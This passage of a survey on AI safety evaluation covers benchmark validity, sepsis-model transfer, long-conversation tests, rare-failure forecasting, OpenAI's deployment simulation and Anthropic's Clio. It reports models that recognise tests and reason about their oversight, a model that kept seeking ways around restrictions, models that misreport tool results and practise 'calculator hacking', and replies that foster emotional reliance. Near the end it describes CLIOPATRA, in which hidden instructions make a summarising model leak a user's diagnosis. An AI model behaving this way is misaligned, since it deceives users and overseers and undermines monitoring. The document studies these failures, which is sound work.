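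*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a randomised study by researchers led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford. The 1,298 participants, all members of the public, either had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or were in a control group without AI. When the researchers gave the models carefully prepared case descriptions, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios. When participants had to explain the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%.

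Participants who had a model did no better than the control group. Without that comparison, the fall wouldn't show that the models were useless, since people might have done even worse without one. A health service that chose a model for its 94.9% score would have expected a large benefit and, if this study is a guide, got none.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes the problem to how developers train models. Models learn to continue text and to give answers people like, and neither teaches them to notice what a patient hasn't mentioned. This is plausible, but the figures could also arise because people overlook a correct suggestion among several wrong ones.

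Some of the difficulty may arise even without a real person. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland et al., 2026) cites a study of 15 leading models on six writing and coding-type tasks. The models did about 39% worse on average when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of all at once.

The three models in the medical study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A higher score on the prepared cases would be poor evidence of that, because the old models had little room left to improve on those cases and still didn't help people. To find out, someone would have to repeat the study with real users.

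Users can also lead a model to wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. Naveed and Fain's personas, for example, had almost the same general-knowledge scores but differed widely in accuracy once a simulated user argued back.

### What the items measure

*Construct validity* is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. A safety test has low construct validity if a model can do well on it without being safe.

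For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Harmlessness is contested, for example, because one team might count a refusal to discuss self-harm as harmless, while another might count it as a failure to help someone in danger.

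Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on items that were easily available, which can introduce hidden limits on what a benchmark tests. For example, AIME is a mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

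These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two assessed the same paper. The review also covers only published research, not companies' private tests. Still, weaknesses were so common that a benchmark's title is little reason to trust it. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Researchers can check validity by comparing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and that the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). If two sycophancy tests and a mathematics test all rank ten models in the same order, the sycophancy tests may be measuring general ability.

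For late harm, *predictive validity* (whether a score predicts what happens afterwards) matters more. A benchmark could agree with several others and still lack it, because all of them might leave out the same thing. To establish predictive validity, researchers need the later outcomes, just as they do to validate a surrogate. Fewer than a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed even compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

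### A sepsis model in new hospitals

A test can measure the right thing in one place and still predict results elsewhere poorly. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

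Researchers often judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model from studies at three sites. When *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent studies covering 922,754 cases, the pooled AUROC was 0.65. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes an external study in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

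Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them can look accurate while giving doctors little new information. It may also perform worse where doctors prescribe differently.

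Epic released a second version in 2022, which avoids some of these problems and lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the original in all four, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

| Health system | AUROC, new version | Alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
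|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even the improved model needed local testing. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The results also depended heavily on the scoring rule. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, they found that staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one true case.

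A better version also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

These studies measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether patients died because a hospital relied on it. The model was also a narrow statistical one, not a chatbot. But the conditions a chatbot runs under may change more often, because a company can alter its instructions, memory or tools without changing the model that was tested.

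### Short tests and long conversations

Most benchmarks score one reply at a time. Researchers studying delusion, dependence and crisis have begun to test whole conversations, usually with one language model playing the user and another grading the replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early example, has 16 cases of 12 turns each about delusions and similar themes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations and looks for behavior such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human contact. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) includes a grade for encouraging dependence, for example by telling a user "I won't leave you".

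The longest of these simulations, in *AI Psychosis* (2026), runs for 34 turns. Its simulated users imitate Reddit posters, because the researchers had no real chatbot conversations from those people.

ImpactBench is much larger, with 48,540 six-turn conversations and ten recent models. In 68.7% of evaluations, the models showed the helpful behaviour that graders were looking for, but they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard by their sister and asked whether Gemini 3.7 Flash understood them better. The model first distinguished its responses from human understanding, but when the user pressed, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A test that stopped after the first question would have recorded only the careful answer.

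Six turns is still very short compared with months of use. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for instance by feeding delusions. The researchers gave each tested model an excerpt of up to 20 messages from one of these conversations, had it write the next reply, and graded the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour.

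The researchers then put more of the original conversation in front of the same excerpts. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional replies also became more common, by about 4 percentage points for every 100 extra messages, even after the researchers accounted for how the chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation. This is direct evidence that a short test can make a model look safer than it is in long use.

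The method has limits. The earlier replies mostly came from GPT-4o, so another model might never have let the conversation reach that point. The user's messages were also fixed, so the test couldn't show how a better reply would have changed what the person wrote next. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Some of this gap is expected because they chose excerpts in which a chatbot had behaved badly. But they also suspect that the original product had instructions or memories of the user that the test lacked, in which case the test understates the risk.

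Researchers have checked parts of these tests. Clinicians gave 24 ratings of whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of conversations with teenagers about mental health. On ImpactBench, the automatic grader agreed with most of the human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The same experts thought only 20 of 33 sets of example conversations adequately tested what they were supposed to measure.

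Neither ImpactBench nor DelusionEval, however, compares a model's score with what later happened to that model's users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a test of support for users' independence doesn't show that users become more independent, and that the conversations in their benchmark can't represent slow processes such as dependence or the loss of a skill. DelusionEval is closer to real outcomes because its transcripts come from 18 people who reported harm, but it has no transcripts from unharmed people, so it can't show how often chatbots behave the same way with them.

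Simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

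Someone in a crisis is probably harder to imitate than a customer returning a parcel, but we can't tell whether tests with simulated users overstate or understate the risk. An overly cooperative simulated user might make a chatbot look safer than it is, but researchers often instruct simulated users to steer the conversation towards trouble, which would make failures look more common. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating their failure rates as estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

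### Models that recognise a test

A language model's reply depends on all the text it receives, including clues about where that text came from. Tests often contain clues like exam-style questions or a request to save a program as "solution.py". If training has made a model more careful in situations that look like tests, it may be less careful with ordinary users, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

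Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. They also searched the reasoning the model writes before it answers, first for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and then for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how it is overseen.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
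| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested at other times, so the second and third rows are more worrying than the first. The highest rates came from alignment tests, where a change in behaviour would matter most. A model that recognises a mathematics competition will presumably try to solve the problem anyway. Automated graders also judged that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations.

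But the table doesn't show how differently GPT-5.2 would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the tests. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the two lower rows could be underestimates.

Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which models continued to misbehave when they knew they were being tested. They say they can't rule out that some of the failures they recorded were also performances by models that knew they were in a test.

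Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that reveal a test, but preparing the conversations can introduce new ones. To protect people's privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced names in their transcripts with invented ones, sometimes full names with professional titles. Such names look odd in a casual chat, and the researchers worry that a model could take them as a sign of a test.

### Turning a failure into a test

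Defenders of benchmarks can reply that developers can fix most of these faults by turning known failures into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes developers doing this with a model that could work on its own for very long periods.

OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored their use. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed. It often kept looking for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but together amounted to something nobody would have approved, so a test of single actions could miss the problem.

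OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. OpenAI also says that improving results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is some evidence that such tests predict behaviour after deployment, but it comes from the company itself and without figures.

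DelusionEval provides independent evidence that known failures can become less common. GPT-5.4 produced delusional replies in 15.6% of cases, less than a third of GPT-4o's rate in the same test. The improvement wasn't steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%). The test would have been useful when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4o, but it didn't exist then because the conversations it uses hadn't happened yet.

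A test built from a failure comes too late for the people whose experience revealed the failure, and the delay can be long when a harm takes time to develop. Suppose a fault in a chatbot harms people after six months of use, and researchers then need two months to trace the cause and another month to write a reliable test. A company that releases a new model every three months will have released two more models before the test is ready, and both may have the same fault.

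Someone also has to pass the lesson on and use it, as the missing sycophancy test at OpenAI showed.

OpenAI's July account suggests that letting a small group use a model under close observation before anyone else does can reduce the harm from the first failure. This works well for unwanted actions that leave a record and that staff can recognise as wrong. It is less promising for cumulative harm, because a record of the assistant's actions might show nothing unusual even if staff were losing a skill or becoming dependent.

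## Estimating rare failures before release

Even a developer who knows what to test for can miss a failure if it is rare enough. Suppose a new model completes 1,000 test conversations without failing. A model that failed once in every 500 conversations would still do so about one time in seven, so the developer needs to know which failure rates are consistent with a result of zero failures.

### The rule of three

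If a model fails independently with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests with no failures, the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is more than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this whenever an operation seems to have no complications.

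If 1,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For a product with 100 million conversations a day, that could mean 300,000 failures daily. To lower that limit to 30 a day, the developer would need 10 million test conversations without a failure.

The true rate could be zero, so the limit isn't an estimate of it. When a side effect comes to light only after a drug's approval, regulators use the rule to decide how common to call it, which can make it look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

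*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to chatbot tests. If an automated grader finds no failures in *n* conversations but catches only half of those that occur, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Similarly, testing a thousand ten-minute conversations supports claims only about conversations of that length, not about a year of use.

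The tests also have to be independent. Suppose 50 volunteers have 20 conversations each, and the harm affects only people who are susceptible to it. The developer has 1,000 conversations but only 50 independent tests of susceptibility, so even if no one is harmed, up to 6% of people could still be susceptible.

Developers can find failures faster by writing prompts designed to cause them, but they can't use those prompts alone to estimate how often the failures will occur after release. A tester who finds one prompt that produces a dangerous answer doesn't know whether users will send something similar every minute or never.

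### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a request it refuses in a test might still get harmful instructions once in 5,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to learn more from a test that found no failures. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries can both receive safe replies in a test even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion and the other 1 in 100. The second query was a near miss, but a count of failures would not show that.

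The researchers first measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query. They can sample many replies and count, or calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence. They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which is higher for riskier queries. A probability of 1 in a million gives a score of −2.6, and a probability of one half gives 0.4.

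Next they take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the test queries, *S*(ψ), scored at least that high. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They choose *a* and *b* to fit the ten points. If users send *n* queries after release, the riskiest should be roughly a one-in-*n* query, so its score comes from setting *S*(ψ) to 1/*n*:

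ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

The formula *p* = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)) turns the score back into a probability.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the score rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.3 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
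| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.7 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1.7% |

A developer may see no harmful replies in testing but can still expect that, among 100,000 queries, one will produce a harmful reply in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and the Gumbel distribution is the one that produces the line. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so their experiments provide better support.

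"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 100,000 model-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects to test forecasts for several Claude models, each made from a small sample of the queries. When a sample of 900 was used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes tested, 72% were. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the truth were 1 in 100. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they reassure the developer, and this method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

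Many small risks can also add up. If the queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability, and found that it could be high even when every individual probability was low.

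These estimates assume that the test queries and the queries after release come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from the same pool. In practice, attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a better model. A company that tested its translation app on menus could fit the line perfectly and still learn nothing about how the app translates the dose on a box of tablets.

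The line is also fitted to only ten points, and Jones and colleagues don't give a margin of error for it. They tested it on query volumes up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. A developer with 1,000 test queries who expects a billion queries from users would have to extend it a thousand times further.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how developers can use *importance sampling* to estimate the rate of harmful replies to a single query with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that often misbehaves, sample replies from it, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each one. If 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is 20,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original's rate of such replies is 0.2 / 20,000,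 or 1 in 100,000. The developer would have to sample the original about 300,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one directly. The estimate would miss any kind of harmful reply that doesn't appear in the unsafe version's sample.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Jones and colleagues need test queries that resemble future use, and past use is the obvious source. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use past conversations in a method called deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model writes the next reply. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations and keep conditions as close as possible to the real product. Before estimating any rates, they run an automated search of the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. They then settle the grading instructions for each kind and record its rate in the new replies as their forecast.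 After release, they check the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine mostly involved dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold for those users and conversations.

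Forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. GPT-5.4 was already out by then, so the new forecasts couldn't have informed the decision to release it.

### How good the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer most wants to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI compared deployment simulation with its existing method, which used hard prompts taken from past conversations in which a model had misbehaved. The comparison covered disallowed content and included only cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of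 13 (54%) for the hard prompts.

The gap between the two methods depends a good deal on one category. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were about extremist content, where the hard prompts had produced no failures with any model and so predicted no change. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then to 0.8, then to 4.6. This again shows that a test with no failures can miss changes in real use, a problem the replay avoided. But in the ten cases where both methods predicted a change, the replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven.

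The team also compared the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with what happened. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
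| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was most accurate in the second row, where false claims about tools had more than tripled and the replay predicted almost exactly that increase. The last row covers *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was furthest off here, with an actual rate 21 times the predicted one.

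OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but copying the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation, because models always invent facts far more often than they produce extremist content.

Williams and colleagues therefore tested their forecasts against exactly that, a forecast that nothing would change. If a behaviour appears *K* times in *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's score is

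−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

which is lower the less surprising the forecast makes the result. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it did not beat the forecast of no change (*p* = 0.66).

The average depended heavily on a few common behaviours. The replay would have had the better average if invented facts, which it forecast poorly, were excluded, and a much worse one if false claims about tools, which it forecast well, were excluded instead. The test covered only 20 categories and one model, too few to show which method is better.

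The team points out that the replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors the replay because it selects categories where a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which those are. The better argument for the replay is that a forecast of no change gives developers no warning of new problems. A developer who relied on it would have had no reason to look into GPT-5.4's claims about tools before releasing it.

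After seeing the outcomes, the team discovered and disclosed that it had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had made its method look better, and the team corrected it. It also corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse. The replay's rate forecasts were still more accurate than those from the hard prompts in six of nine categories, but the team no longer treats that comparison as a proper confirmation.

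### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users behave differently with the new model or because the simulation isn't faithful to the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

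This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. A model's use of tools is the hardest part to simulate. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

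The team used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then judged which of two sessions was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, which is close to chance. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still notice a difference.

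The replay is also meant to reveal problems nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of dishonest behaviour the team knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. However, this is a single example identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

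The search found nothing new in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The team assumes that it would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and calculates that a behaviour with a rate above about 3 in 100,000 would almost certainly have appeared that often. The search could easily have missed a behaviour that occurred once in a million replies, or a common one that it didn't flag as a problem.

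Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose that nearly all such failures happen in the 1% of conversations where someone mentions a personal crisis. The failure rate within that group is 1 in 100,000, so replaying 500,000 of those conversations should produce about five failures. The developer can then divide the observed rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate. This works if someone has guessed correctly where the failures are concentrated, so OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing.

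### What outsiders can estimate

Independent researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for agreeing to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether replaying this public data could substitute for replaying OpenAI's. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in private data.

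The public conversations were a rough but useful substitute for private data. For three recent GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates from public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public data, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use public data to spot a large difference between models but shouldn't rely on it for a small one.

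It was much less accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising because few people used chatbots that way in 2023. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The sample therefore provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of messages.

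Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which matters when judging whether it misled someone deliberately. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without that reasoning, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations also let researchers compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Either ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or both methods mainly measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They also worry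 that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might rate other OpenAI models too favourably. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Only OpenAI's models have been checked against private data, so the results for the other three developers are less certain.

Researchers can also estimate rare failures without any real conversations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for models that they can access only by sending prompts and reading replies. They generate each prompt by using a fixed rule to turn random numbers into 40 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from another model's vocabulary. They then measure the severity of each reply. In their main test, they used length as the measure, since a reply that runs to thousands of tokens wastes money and computing power.

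To reach the rare cases, they keep the worst tenth of the prompts, make small random changes to them, and retain only changes that produce replies at least as severe as the cutoff. They then keep the worst tenth of the new set, and so on. With one version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worst tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced at least 878 tokens. The cutoff rose to 1,719 in the second round and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth, 33.5% of the prompts reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of such a reply is therefore

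0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would probably have produced only one or two replies that long, too few for a good estimate.

The method's weakness is its prompts, since hardly anyone types 40 randomly chosen tokens into a chatbot. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts first sent to Claude. The estimate also depends on which model's vocabulary supplies the tokens. For one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the estimated probability of an over-long reply was 54.5% with tokens from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with tokens from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures allow controlled comparisons between models but aren't estimates of how often something happens in real use.

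The tests covered only excessive length and repetition, which a program can measure on a continuous scale. The method needs such a scale because it approaches the target in stages. It would be harder to use for a failure that is either present or absent, such as telling someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe.

### Bad replies and harmed people

Except for the few that deal with length or repetition, these methods estimate how often a model gives a kind of reply that someone has judged bad. They cover rare harms well when the danger lies in the reply itself, as in the mushroom example, but they cover cumulative harm only to the extent that it is visible in individual replies.

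Of OpenAI's 20 categories, encouraging emotional reliance is the closest to a cumulative harm. The grader looks for replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity, or that manipulate the user. The replay forecast a slightly lower rate of these replies than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's. Even an accurate forecast would not have shown how many people became dependent.

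A rate per reply also doesn't show how the bad replies are distributed among users. At the actual rate of 32.1 per 100,000, a million replies would include 321 that encourage reliance. These could go to 321 people, who might each ignore a single odd remark, or to ten people who each get about 32. The second case is much more worrying, and detecting it would require a developer to track replies to the same person. Williams and colleagues sampled replies individually, after software had removed the details that link conversations to accounts.

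A replay also cannot capture how a person changes, as the mathematics tutor case showed. If a new version is more flattering, people may ask it for reassurance more often, argue with it less, and stop checking its answers with friends.

Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users wrote caused only modest errors, which suggests that people don't change their habits much when OpenAI updates a model. But they measured outcomes for GPT-5.4 one to three weeks after its release. That is long enough to check a forecast about calculator hacking, but a user slowly becoming dependent might still have been writing much the same messages as before.

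## Finding late harm after release and tracing its cause

Once a model is in general use, its developer can study real conversations instead of simulating them, and people outside the company can describe what happened to them. But someone still has to find the harm among an enormous number of ordinary conversations and then work out whether the product caused it, which is usually much harder.

### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

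Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a company can't simply have its staff read everything. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic has language models read the conversations. One model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means groups the summaries by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group centre and moving every centre to the average of its members.

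Another model then gives each group a title and a short description. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. The analyst sees only a map of the remaining groups. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

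Clio is well suited to finding harm from unforeseen uses because nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. If patients began using a translation app to read the dose on boxes of tablets, a group of conversations about medicine labels would appear on Clio's map. Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's staff found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke the company's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

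Clio is much less useful for detecting rare harm. Tamkin and colleagues say that it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it would miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't establish that a behaviour never happens, or show what people do after they close the app.

Cumulative harm is also hard to detect, because Clio groups conversations rather than people. Someone who asks for reassurance about her marriage every night for a year adds 365 conversations to a group about relationships, and the group's description won't show that one person wrote them all. The map can show how fast a group is growing, but Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that Anthropic's public descriptions don't make clear how well Clio can detect trends over time.

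When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A company could follow a person's use over time in the same way, but this would require linking results to individuals, which Clio's ordinary design prevents.

Even Clio's full protections may be weaker than they look. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Suppose an attacker knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms, and wants to know her diagnosis. He submits near-identical chats about a woman of that age with that symptom, numbering one fewer than the minimum group size. If Clio groups her real conversation with them, the group is just large enough to keep. His chats contain hidden instructions that make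 the summarising model repeat the diagnosis in the group's description.

The researchers tested an attack on Clio using invented medical conversations. They recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost every diagnosis they extracted was right. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more chats.

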